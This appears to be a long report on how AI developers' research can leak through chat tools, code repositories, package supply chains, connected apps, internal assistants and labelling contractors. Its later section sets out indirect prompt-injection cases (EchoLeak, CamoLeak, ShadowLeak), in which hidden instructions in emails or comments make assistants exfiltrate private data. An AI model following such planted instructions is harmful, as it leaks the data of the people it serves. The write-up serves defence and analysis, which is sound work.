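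Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, used public Google Docs to manage projects for Google, Meta and xAI. Business Insider discovered this in 2025 and reviewed 85 documents totalling thousands of pages, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. The documents contained internal instructions, training data and project materials, and at least seven were confidential instruction manuals for Google's work. Outsiders could edit some of the files as well as read them.

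Contractors described the system as "incredibly janky". Sharing files by link was probably convenient because it avoided setting up an account for each new worker. Business Insider's review shows that outsiders could read the files, but not that a competitor did.

The developers could not have prevented this exposure through their own settings, because Scale AI controlled the sharing. Even if Google had banned public links for all its employees, anyone with the address could still have opened its manuals.

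### Administrators, vendors and courts

Some people can read a company's messages in channels they haven't joined. Stanford University tells its Slack users that an administrator's ordinary search doesn't cover private channels the administrator hasn't joined. But on Slack's more expensive plans, workspace owners can apply to export private channels and direct messages as well as public channels. An intruder who took over the account of an owner with that permission could get more from it than from any researcher's account.

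Companies also share Slack channels with partners and suppliers. A partner's export can include messages that the developer's staff wrote, with their display names, but not the files they uploaded. Slack keeps or deletes each message according to the retention settings of the company whose member sent it, so if a supplier quotes a developer's idea in a reply, the developer cannot set a date for deleting that reply.

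The vendor's servers normally have to process messages in readable form to make them searchable. The vendor can restrict and record its own staff's access, but the customer has to trust it to do so. According to OnlyCFO, Salesforce helped Rippling search Slack's logs in the Deel investigation, and most companies do not have such detailed records themselves. A vendor with such records may know what its customers' employees have been searching for. At an AI developer, a sudden run of searches for one obscure technique could hint at the direction of its research, even to someone who could not read the messages.

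Courts can also require access. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including chat messages. After the February ruling, Rippling announced in *Federal Court Rejects Deel's Ploy to Evade American Justice* that it could now demand such documents from Deel. Judges can limit who sees confidential material, often to lawyers and expert witnesses, but it still ends up on more computers. Investigators can also serve a warrant on the vendor, and a court may forbid the vendor from telling its customer.

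### Limiting access, retention and sharing

In the Disney case the thief used a valid account, and in the Rippling case the alleged spy used his own. Scale AI's documents required no account. Nothing indicates that anyone broke into Slack or Google in any of the three cases, so a developer can reduce the same risks by limiting what an account or a link can open.

Private channels are the simplest way to limit what each account can read. If a company has 3,000 channels and a typical employee belongs to 30, that employee's stolen account opens all 3,000 when the channels are public, but only 1 percent of them when they are private. Private channels would have kept a payroll manager out of the sales team's discussions, but they would not keep out a spy on the sales team, and a senior researcher's account may still open hundreds of them. They also hide useful knowledge from colleagues, so a team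 may repeat an experiment that another team has already tried. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nevertheless treat this kind of separation, which they call compartmentalization, as the central principle of protecting insights, with stricter forms at each level from ISL2 to ISL5.

If the hypothetical developer with 62.5 million messages deleted everything after 90 days, about 3.1 million messages, or 5 percent, would remain. But these would be the newest, and a recent training method is likely to be worth more to a competitor than one from five years ago. Deletion also does little to stop someone who reads the messages as they arrive, as O'Brien allegedly did for months.

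Deletion can also be incomplete. On some plans, a company can remove messages from channels but keep them available in exports. Deleting a shared Google Drive file from Slack leaves the original in Drive. Administrators may let members set their own retention periods for private conversations. A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to keep the relevant messages, whatever its usual retention schedule.

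A developer can turn off public links to documents and allow sharing only with named accounts. This would have kept strangers out of Scale AI's documents, and it lets the owner withdraw access when a contractor leaves. Someone with permission to read a document can still photograph the screen or retype the important paragraph. The developer also needs its contractors to apply the same rule to their own copies.

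### Customer-held encryption keys

Vendors usually encrypt stored messages with keys they control, but some large customers pay to control the keys themselves. The vendor's servers then usually have to send a request to the customer's key service each time they need to decrypt something. The customer can see a record of these requests and cut off access by refusing them. A thief who copied the vendor's disks would get only encrypted text.

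These keys don't protect against a stolen employee account, because the service decrypts messages for anyone signed in with the right permissions. Kramer would have seen the same channels even with these keys in place. The vendor's servers also still handle readable text when they display or search it.

A stricter version encrypts each document on the user's computer before it reaches the vendor, so the vendor never has a readable copy. Google offers this for some of its services and calls it client-side encryption. The vendor's servers can't search the encrypted text, so the customer loses some of the features that made the service attractive.

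### Hosted and self-hosted software

A developer can also self-host its chat and document software, which means running it on servers the developer controls. The vendor's staff then could not read the messages, and a warrant would normally have to go to the developer itself. The developer can put these servers behind the same access gateway and egress limits as its other internal systems. With egress limited to 1 megabit per second, a download the size of Disney's would take 102 days, but a short research note would still get through.

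Self-hosting does not change what an employee's account can open. The developer's own administrators run the system instead of the vendor's, and a rival's lawyers can still demand relevant messages in a lawsuit. The developer also has to install security updates promptly and watch for intruders at all hours.

Large vendors may do that work better, because they can spread the cost of a big security team over many customers and fix a flaw for all of them at once. In July 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that organisations ran themselves. Microsoft said the version it hosts for customers was not affected.

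Large hosting companies can be breached too. According to The Star, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress in June 2024 about how Chinese hackers had used the company's systems to attack federal government networks. A vendor with thousands of customers is also a more attractive target than any one of them. For a developer worried mainly about criminals and stolen passwords, a well-run commercial service with narrow permissions may be the safer choice. The case for self-hosting is stronger for a developer worried mainly about a state with the resources to attack the vendor, provided the developer can defend its own servers against the same attacker.

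Logs are another advantage of commercial services, though customers may not get all of them automatically. Rippling apparently needed Salesforce's help to reconstruct what O'Brien had searched for. A developer that hosts its own software can choose what to record, but has to store the records where an intruder or a dishonest administrator cannot alter them.

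## Code repositories and the software they depend on

A chat message may reveal that a new training method worked, but the code contains the exact steps and settings. A competitor with enough chips could run that code.

Engineers keep code in repositories, which store files together with the history of every change. Many companies rent repository space from a hosting service such as GitHub, which Microsoft owns. To work on a project, an engineer clones the repository, which normally copies all its files and their history to a laptop or another machine. After editing the code, the engineer opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before they merge it into the main version. An automated build system tests the code and turns it into a program that people can run. Both the engineer's machine and the build system download packages, ready-made pieces of software, from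 public collections such as npm and PyPI.

| Part | How material can leak | How someone can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Code host | An employee makes a private repository public by mistake | A thief uses a stolen account or access token |
| Copy on a laptop | A thief takes the laptop, or malware copies the files | Malware acts through the engineer's signed-in account |
| Build system | It packs internal files into a public release | An outsider gets it to run their code |
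| Outside packages | A malicious package sends files and passwords to a stranger | An attacker takes over a package the company already uses |

Egress limits protect code little better than they protect research notes. A training pipeline of 50,000 lines, at about 40 bytes per line, is 2 megabytes and would take 16 seconds to leave the network at 1 megabit per second. The limits also do not cover code on GitHub or messages on Slack.

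Most of these weaknesses are the same at home and in the office, since an engineer at headquarters also clones code and downloads packages. Laptop theft is the main exception. A developer can reduce that risk by having engineers edit code on machines in a data centre, so that the laptop displays the code without storing it.

### Reuters' report on OpenAI

In November 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had stored most of its code in a single repository, known as a monorepo. Anyone with access to it could therefore see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The report, which AsiaOne republished, relied on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said the company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, and that some employees worried a determined thief could find crucial information there.

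OpenAI employees had raised such concerns with senior leaders and the board for years. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. Some concluded from these conversations that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

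The monorepo was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred some thieves. Its complexity offers less protection now that an AI agent can search that much code quickly.

Three of Reuters' sources also said that researchers' changes to OpenAI's internal tools for testing AI systems had not always gone through regular security reviews, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of the Reuters report. OpenAI says it now carries out such reviews periodically.

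OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all of its code, critical details of its models or their weights. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI's reply and the complaints may both be right, because many of the complaints concern earlier years. But OpenAI did not say that it holds all of its most sensitive work separately, and outsiders can't tell what remains in the monorepo. The report doesn't show that anyone stole research from the monorepo, or that the practices it describes led to the recording device found in an OpenAI conference room.

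OpenAI has since put more people on the problem. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, took charge of securing its internal systems, and in August he reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one person familiar with the matter. If that figure is right, OpenAI gave up a considerable amount of other work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on his blog, in *The Defender's Window*, that the company uses its own models to help secure its code. In November the company announced a new round of internal security tests with an outside firm, Cathedral Systems.

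### From a public forum to the monorepo

Researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, reached OpenAI's monorepo in July 2026 and then reported how they had done it. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, describes four stages:

1. The researchers found a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's community forum and used it to take control of the forum on 25 July.
2. Because OpenAI had also set up part of its sign-in system wrongly, they could take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had logged in to the forum.
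3. One of these accounts belonged to an OpenAI employee who had connected Codex, the company's coding agent, to its GitHub repositories.
4. Through that connection, the researchers opened a harmless pull request in the monorepo, and stopped.

The whole process took less than 72 hours, and Anthropic's Claude models helped with the technical work. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after receiving the report. The researchers showed that an outsider could reach the monorepo, but they chose not to read the source code, so they didn't establish how much research was visible inside. They didn't need the employee's laptop or home network.

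A dishonest employee already has a working account, so they could start at the last stage. Engineers routinely clone repositories, so one more clone may not look suspicious in the logs.

### Why companies use monorepos, and what splitting one costs

Suppose 40 projects all use the same code for loading training data, and an engineer finds a mistake in it. In a monorepo, the engineer can correct the code and update all 40 projects in one change, then test them together. If each project has its own repository, the engineer may need 40 pull requests. At 15 minutes each, those would take 10 hours, and some projects will probably keep using the old version for months.

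A monorepo also lets a researcher look up how another team solved a similar problem. AI coding agents benefit too, because they work by searching the code and tracing how its parts fit together. Erik Avakian, a security adviser whom Plumb interviewed, pointed out that the same abilities help an intruder who takes over the agent.

Ideally a company would keep one repository and hide the sensitive folders from most employees. Google built a system that could do this. Two of its engineers, Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg, wrote in 2016 that it held about two billion lines of code and could restrict access to individual files, although full-time engineers could still see more than 99 percent of them. GitHub's permissions apply to a whole repository, so anyone who can read one folder can read the rest, although a company can require particular people to approve changes to a folder.

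A GitHub customer that wants to hide a project therefore has to move it to a separate repository. Someone has to separate the project from the shared code, rebuild its automated tests and decide who gets access. Deleting the folder from the monorepo leaves the old files in the repository's history unless the company rewrites that history, and engineers who have already cloned the repository keep their copies. After the move, a researcher outside the project can no longer check whether a change to shared code will break it.

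Because of these costs, it makes sense to separate only the most valuable projects, as OpenAI says it has done. Avakian also recommended separate repositories for code that needs different levels of trust. A separate repository, like a private chat channel, reduces the number of accounts that would be useful to a thief, but it does not stop a dishonest member of the project.

### Passwords and keys left in code

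Programs often need a password or key to use another service, and the quickest way to provide one is to type it into the code. Anyone who can read the code can then use the key. Even if an engineer later deletes the key from the code, it remains in the repository's history, so the company also has to cancel it.

In May 2025 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had left one of the company's keys in public code on GitHub. For about two months, the key gave access to unreleased Grok models and to private ones apparently made for working with internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and X. GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed keys, had warned the employee at the beginning of March, but the key still worked at the end of April. Anyone who found it could have sent prompts to the models but not downloaded their weights.

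Wiz, a cloud security company that Google now owns, looked for similar mistakes at the private companies on the Forbes AI 50 list. Its *Exposure Report* found that 65 percent had exposed working passwords or keys on GitHub, according to SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (November 2025). The percentage excludes a few companies with no presence on GitHub.

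Wiz searched more widely than an ordinary scan would. It covered old versions of files, build system logs, and deleted forks (copies of a repository). It also searched the personal repositories of probable employees, whom it identified from accounts that followed the company on GitHub or contributed to its code, and from related accounts on other sites. It looked for types of key specific to AI services, which many scanners miss.

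Wiz found an exposed key at a company with no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub. It found none at another company, which had 60 public repositories, so a larger presence on GitHub doesn't make leaks inevitable. At one unnamed company, a key in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 private models. Employees' keys for Weights & Biases, a service for tracking experiments, exposed the training data of many private models at the same company.

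Wiz sells tools for finding exposed keys, so it benefits from an alarming result. A company that exposed one minor key also counts the same toward the 65 percent as a company that exposed its models. The 50 companies include Anthropic, but most are not frontier developers, and Wiz named only a few of the companies with leaks. The survey is good evidence that such mistakes are common in the industry, but weak evidence about any particular frontier developer.

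Nearly half of Wiz's warnings failed to reach the company or got no reply. If a company has no working address for security reports, a key may stay usable long after a stranger has found it.

### The release of Claude Code's source

A developer can also publish its code by mistake. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which customers install on their own computers. In spring 2026 Anthropic accidentally released the agent's source code in a map file on npm, as the security firm Halborn (2026) noted.

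Companies often compress a program of this kind before they publish it, which makes the code hard to read. A map file connects the compressed version to the original so that engineers can trace errors, and it may include the original in full. Anthropic's map file contained roughly half a million lines of code. The company blamed human error in packaging the release and said the release had exposed no customer data or credentials.

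The model weights were not in the package, because Claude Code sends its requests to models on Anthropic's servers. But competitors could study how Anthropic instructs the model, gives it tools and manages long tasks. Anthropic could remove the file from npm, but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

A developer can guard against such mistakes with a check in the build system that lists every file in a release and stops if it finds an unexpected one.

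### The TanStack attack

In May 2026 attackers reached OpenAI through TanStack, a collection of free packages for building user interfaces. Its packages have more than 177 million downloads a week, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. This was a supply-chain attack in two stages, in which the attackers first misused TanStack's build system and then infected the companies that installed its packages. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises TanStack's investigation:

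1. On 10 May an attacker opened a pull request that looked harmless.
2. TanStack's build system automatically ran code from it with too many permissions. The code planted malicious files in a cache, where the system keeps files for reuse.
3. The next day, TanStack's staff merged unrelated changes, and the build system loaded the planted files while preparing a release.
4. The malicious code used the build system's own permission to publish on npm. In six minutes it released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

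The attackers published infected versions of TanStack's npm packages without needing to steal its npm credentials. On any computer that installed one, the malware ran automatically and collected passwords and keys for cloud services and GitHub. If the victim maintained other packages, the malware tried to publish infected versions of those as well. Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes, helped by an error in the malware that broke some of TanStack's tests.

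OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) states that the malware infected two employees' devices and accessed a small number of the internal repositories those employees could open. According to OpenAI, it took "limited credential material" from the repositories but no other information or code. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials or accessed customer data. An outside forensics firm took part in the investigation, but the published conclusions are OpenAI's own.

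The affected repositories contained signing certificates, which let a phone or computer confirm that an app came from OpenAI. A thief with one of these might have been able to make a fake ChatGPT app look genuine. OpenAI replaced the certificates and gave Mac users until 12 June to update their apps.

After an earlier attack on Axios, another popular package, OpenAI had begun setting its employees' devices to block newly published packages, which would have prevented this infection. It was introducing the setting in phases, and the two infected devices did not have it yet. OpenAI does not mention where the employees were working, but the package would have installed the same way in an office.

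Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, lost much more in the same attack. The malware ran on its build machines on 11 May. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the company replaced the credentials it believed were exposed but missed one. On 14 May a thief used that credential to start copying all of Grafana's repositories, and the security team learned of it about 43 hours later from a ransom demand. Grafana refused to pay. It froze non-critical code changes for more than a week and checked 1,200 repositories for tampering. Some of the copied repositories also held internal business information because teams had stored documents in them.

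The hackers also claimed to have taken about 450 repositories from Mistral, the French AI developer. On a hacking forum, they offered to sell roughly 5 gigabytes of files supposedly related to training and running its models. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* noted that no public evidence confirmed the files were authentic. Mistral acknowledged that attackers had contaminated some of its software packages but said its core systems and user data were unaffected.

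GitHub confirmed that it had itself lost about 3,800 internal repositories through a malicious code-editor add-on, which Notebookcheck (2026) traced to the TanStack attack. The security of code that an AI developer stores on GitHub therefore also depends on what software GitHub's engineers install.

A malicious package can also affect an AI developer through its suppliers. Mercor, which provides training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach linked to an attack on LiteLLM, a package for connecting programs to AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the breach may have exposed sensitive company and user data.

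### Key scanning, fixed versions and isolated builds

Key scanners search code for text that looks like a password or key, and some can block an upload that contains one. A scanner could have stopped the xAI employee from publishing the key if it covered the repository the employee used. GitGuardian found that key, but it remained usable because nobody cancelled it. At OpenAI, removing credentials from the repositories beforehand would have left the malware with less to steal. A scanner would not have flagged Claude Code's source, which apparently contained no keys.

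A project can avoid picking up new releases automatically by keeping a list of the exact version of each package it uses. The list usually includes a digital fingerprint of each package, and installation fails if the contents don't match. A company that rebuilt an existing project from such a list on 11 May would have received the older, safe versions of TanStack's packages. An engineer who updated the packages that evening, or added one to a new project, could still have installed the malware.

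The age rule that OpenAI was introducing also covers those cases. With a 24-hour waiting period, for example, a package that researchers identify as malicious after 20 minutes never reaches the company's computers. But urgent security fixes also have to wait unless someone makes an exception. The rule works only if somebody else discovers the problem in time. TanStack acknowledged that the malware could have gone unnoticed for much longer if it had not broken the tests.

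OpenAI was also adding software to check where new packages came from, but that check alone might have let the malicious versions through. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages* relays reports that the malware could create valid records of a package's origin. The records would have been accurate in one respect, since TanStack's real build system had published the packages.

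An isolated build runs on a fresh, temporary machine with only the files and permissions it needs. If TanStack had kept code from strangers' pull requests away from the cache it used for releases, the planted files would never have reached npm. At Grafana, isolation could have exposed fewer credentials to the malware. The thief first used the missed credential 60 hours after the malware ran, so a token that expired after an hour would have been useless by then, unless the thief had also stolen a way to create new ones. Grafana has since moved to short-lived credentials with narrower permissions.

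Isolating the build system would not have protected OpenAI's two employees, because the malware ran on their own devices. Protecting employees would also require engineers to install and test packages in an isolated environment, separate from the accounts they use to reach the company's code.

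## Connected apps, AI assistants and outside contractors

A connected app has an employee's permission to use their accounts, whereas a malicious package has to infect a computer first. Meeting-notes tools, sales assistants and coding agents often have this kind of permission. An outside company usually runs the app, so a developer that has secured its own laptops and servers can still lose data through a break-in at that company. Internal AI assistants and contractors present a similar problem because they also need access to confidential material to be useful.

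### How an app keeps its access

Suppose an employee wants a meeting-notes app to read their calendar and documents. They could give the app their password, but most services offer a safer method based on a standard called OAuth:

1. The app sends the employee to the document service's own sign-in page.
2. The employee signs in there, with a hardware security key if the company requires one, and approves a list of permissions.
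3. The service gives the app an access token, which often expires after about an hour. It may also give the app a refresh token, which the app can exchange for new access tokens.
4. The app's maker stores the refresh token on its own servers and uses it whenever the app needs data.

The app never receives the password, and the employee can cancel its access without affecting anything else. But the refresh token still works after the employee logs out, so the app can continue to read new documents. Some refresh tokens last for months, or until someone cancels them, and people forget about apps they tried once.

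A thief who copies these tokens from the maker's servers does not need a password, a hardware key or a managed device, because the employee has already passed those checks. The thief's requests may also look like the app's usual ones in the logs. Because the maker stores tokens for all its customers, one break-in can expose data at hundreds of companies.

Remote work has little to do with this risk, because employees at headquarters approve the same permissions as remote employees, and the app's maker stores their tokens in the same place.

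### The Salesloft Drift compromise

Drift, made by Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies use to talk to potential customers on their websites. Many of these companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records. Salesloft reported that an intruder got into its GitHub account between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud servers and took customers' tokens.

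Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thief then used the tokens to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, from 8 August until at least 18 August. The thief searched the exported data for passwords and for keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the main purpose of the theft was to collect these credentials. Support records can contain them because customers sometimes paste a password or key into a request for help.

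Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. Some customers therefore did not learn that they might be at risk until more than a week after the first tokens were cancelled.

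Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", according to CyberScoop. The count covers organisations that the thief could have reached as well as those that lost data. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a frontier AI developer lost research. Sales records seldom contain research, but an app with permission to read documents, chat or code could expose it in the same way.

Customers could have limited where the tokens worked, but updating their software would not have prevented the theft, because the thief did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce itself. Okta, which sells sign-in software, said that someone had tried to use a stolen token on its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Anthropic applies a similar rule to its sensitive resources.

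A developer can also require an administrator to approve each app, and can refuse apps that request more access than they need. A meeting-notes app may need only one calendar and one folder but request access to every document the employee can open. Regular reviews would remove unused connections. These measures reduce the number of companies that hold tokens and how much data each token can open, but an administrator might well have approved Drift, which was an established product. Staff who wait a week for approval may also turn to tools the company does not know about.

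### The Mixpanel breach

Some suppliers hold no tokens for a developer's systems but receive a copy of some of its data. Until November 2025, OpenAI used one such supplier, Mixpanel, to analyse how people used the website where programmers manage their access to OpenAI's models.

The Mixpanel breach began with a fraudulent text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025). The attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported a dataset. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel became aware of the attacker on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI announced the breach the next day.

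| Possibly exposed | Not exposed |
|---|---|
| Names and email addresses | Passwords, API keys and session tokens |
| Approximate location, such as a city | Chats, prompts and the models' answers |
| Browser and operating system | Records of API use |
| The website that referred the user | Payment details |
| User and organisation ID numbers | Government identity documents |

OpenAI first described the people affected as users of its API. In December it clarified that they also included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the developer website, and said it had already notified them.

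The thief obtained no model weights or research. But a list of OpenAI API users, with their browsers and organisation IDs, could help someone write a convincing fake email from OpenAI, and the company warned its users about this. Such a leak may therefore be the start of an attack on one of OpenAI's customers.

OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its other suppliers. The harm was limited mainly because OpenAI had never sent Mixpanel anything more sensitive. Sending random ID numbers instead of names and email addresses could have reduced the harm further, but it would have made it harder for OpenAI's staff to connect a problem on the website with a particular customer.

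### The chance that at least one supplier has a breach

Suppose a developer has 100 suppliers, each with a 1 percent chance of a damaging breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance that all 100 suppliers avoid one is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 percent. The chance of at least one breach is therefore about 63 percent. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and the result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

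| Suppliers | 0.5% yearly chance each | 1% yearly chance each | 2% yearly chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% | 87% |
| 300 | 78% | 95% | More than 99% |

Treating suppliers as independent is a poor assumption because they use one another's products. Mixpanel says it has more than 11,000 corporate customers (Jungco, 2025, *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach*). Several of a developer's suppliers might use Mixpanel, connect the same sales tool or install the same package.

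In an extreme case, all 100 suppliers depend on one component that has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, and they have no other weaknesses. Each supplier still has a 1 percent chance of a breach, but the chance of at least one breach falls from 63 percent to 1 percent. Any breach would affect all 100 suppliers at once, so the average number of breaches a year is still one.

A more realistic mixture might combine a 0.5 percent annual chance of a separate breach at each supplier with a 0.5 percent annual chance that a shared component fails. The chance of at least one breach is then about 40 percent. There is also a one in 200 chance that all the suppliers are breached together, which would be practically impossible if the breaches were independent. A developer prepared for only one supplier breach at a time could be overwhelmed in such a year.

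One breach can also lead to another. The Drift thief searched the stolen records for keys to other services, and any that still worked could have given the thief access to more companies. An attacker targeting one developer can start with its weakest supplier, so the average supplier's security may be a poor guide to the risk.

The suppliers also differ in what they hold. A breach at a code host could reveal a training pipeline, while one at a catering company might reveal the staff's lunch orders. It therefore makes more sense for a developer to rank its suppliers by what a thief could reach through each than to count them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce supply chain checks at ISL3, and at the strictest levels they would divide up the supply chain as well as the developer's own staff.

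### Internal AI assistants

An employee who wants to know why a project changed direction can ask an internal AI assistant instead of searching through chat, documents and code. The assistant must be able to read all three to answer well. For security purposes, it is an account with very broad read access that works much faster than a person.

Anthropic used a model in this way to check its August 2026 *Risk Report*. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company gave a copy of its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The 24-minute review revealed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the company's estimate of risk, and it criticised the decision to remove one incident entirely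 from the public version.

Anthropic wanted this information and chose to publish it. But an assistant with the same access might answer a question about an unreleased training method just as quickly, whether the person asking was a researcher on the project, a curious colleague or a thief using a stolen account.

At a hypothetical company with 100,000 internal documents, a new engineer might be allowed to open 5,000. If an AI assistant answers the engineer's questions from the whole collection, the engineer can learn things from the other 95,000 without opening them, which would undo much of the company's compartmentalization. Telling the model to keep restricted material secret is a weak safeguard, because the model can reveal a document's substance in a summary without quoting it.

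A more reliable approach is to check the user's permissions before the model receives any text:

1. The employee signs in and asks a question.
2. A search program looks for relevant passages.
3. For each passage, the program checks whether this employee may open the original document.
4. It discards the passages that fail the check and sends the rest to the model.
5. The model writes an answer from what it has received.

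The model then cannot disclose a restricted passage, however the employee words the question. But the check has to use up-to-date permissions, and many search programs keep their own copy of the documents, which they update at intervals. If the copy updates overnight, an employee who leaves a project in the morning could still get answers about it that afternoon.

Permission checks also depend on someone having set the permissions sensibly. Many companies have old documents that all employees may open but few know about. Employees could always have found them with enough patience, but a good assistant will now find them in response to a vague question.

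An AI assistant's answer can reach people who aren't allowed to read the documents it was based on. If a senior researcher asks a question in a channel with 300 members, the assistant should check that all 300, not only the researcher, may read the documents it uses. A company might also train a model on its internal documents so that the model can answer without searching them. No program can then check permissions passage by passage, because the information has become part of the model's weights. The company would have to limit who can use the model, or train it only on documents that all its users may read.

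### Hidden instructions in messages and documents

Permission checks restrict the employee who asks the question, but they do not stop an outsider from sending that employee a message containing instructions for the assistant. When the assistant reads the message, it may follow the instructions as if they came from the employee. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, is possible because a language model receives the employee's question and the retrieved text together and has no completely reliable way to tell which parts are commands.

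Researchers at Aim Security demonstrated the problem in 2025 with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. An outsider could send an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot later used that email to answer a question, the instructions could make it gather other internal data and send it out in a request that the attacker could observe, without the victim clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attack got past several defences, including a filter for malicious instructions.

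Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it and said it knew of no attack on a customer.

In June 2025 Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found a similar flaw, CamoLeak, which let hidden comments on GitHub control the answers that GitHub Copilot Chat gave to other users. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* explains that the flaw could silently expose source code and keys from private repositories. Mayraz also extracted descriptions of unfixed security flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*. He was testing the product and reported the flaw to GitHub, but for a developer that keeps its training code there, a leak of this kind would be closer to a theft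 of research than anything in the Drift or Mixpanel cases.

In both cases the assistant could have checked permissions perfectly and still leaked the data. It was working for an employee who was entitled to read the private material, so the outsider didn't need permission to open anything.

GitHub had dealt with a related flaw in Copilot Chat a year earlier. In June 2024, the programmer Simon Willison explained that an assistant that sees both private data and text from untrusted people can leak the data if it can also display images from the internet, because the request for an image can carry information to whoever runs the server. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* lists several other products with the same weakness. GitHub responded to the flaw by blocking images from untrusted websites. CamoLeak got around the newer protections by using GitHub's own infrastructure, and GitHub then turned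 off images in Copilot Chat altogether. EchoLeak used a Microsoft address that Copilot already trusted.

Removing images blocks only one of the ways an assistant can leak data. ShadowLeak was a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which could read a user's Gmail and visit websites. An attacker could hide instructions in an email that made the assistant find sensitive messages and send their contents to the attacker's site. Researchers tested the attack repeatedly, and it worked every time. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, the data left from OpenAI's servers instead of the user's browser, so the user's employer might have found no trace of the leak in its own records.

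A developer can train its models to ignore instructions in retrieved text, which makes these attacks less likely to work but does not prevent them all. A stronger defence is to remove one of the conditions that Willison described. For example, an assistant that reads research documents could have no access to the internet or to email from outsiders. It could not then compare an internal result with a newly published paper, so the company might offer a second assistant that can browse the web but not read internal files.

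This separation works less well against insiders. An employee could hide instructions in a document that a more senior colleague's assistant will later read. The assistant might then copy restricted material into a document that the employee can open, without sending anything outside the company. Limiting where an assistant may write would help, as would asking the user to approve each transfer, if users read the requests before approving them.

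### Contractors and data-labelling firms

Developers need large numbers of people to compare models' answers, write example conversations and look for harmful behaviour. They get much of this work through data-labelling firms, which recruit and manage the workers. The workers are insiders, but the developer may never have interviewed them.

Most of these workers see how a model behaves before its release but do not need to see model weights or training code. Their instructions can also show what a developer is trying to improve, as the manuals for Google in Scale AI's public documents did. A labelling firm may work for several competing developers, as Scale AI and Mercor have done, so a single breach or dishonest manager could expose more than one developer.

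The *Risk Report* shows how many people this can involve. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and produced about 133 million exchanges with its models. Outside vendors vetted these workers. Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors' checks were inadequate, and that before April 2026 someone seeking to build a biological or chemical weapon could probably have got a job with one of them. A foreign intelligence service might have placed someone there just as easily. If one in 10,000 of these workers were willing to sell access, that would be about five people.

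Traffic from these workers' platforms also carried an internal-use label meant for Anthropic's own staff. The label switched off the filters that normally block help with biological weapons, and it stopped suspicious exchanges from being recorded for review. For eleven months, nobody could have found such an exchange without going back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during that period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the others came from exercises in which workers tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that few workers were seeking help with biological weapons. It provides little evidence about espionage, because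 the model was checking for biological content, not for people collecting answers for a competitor.

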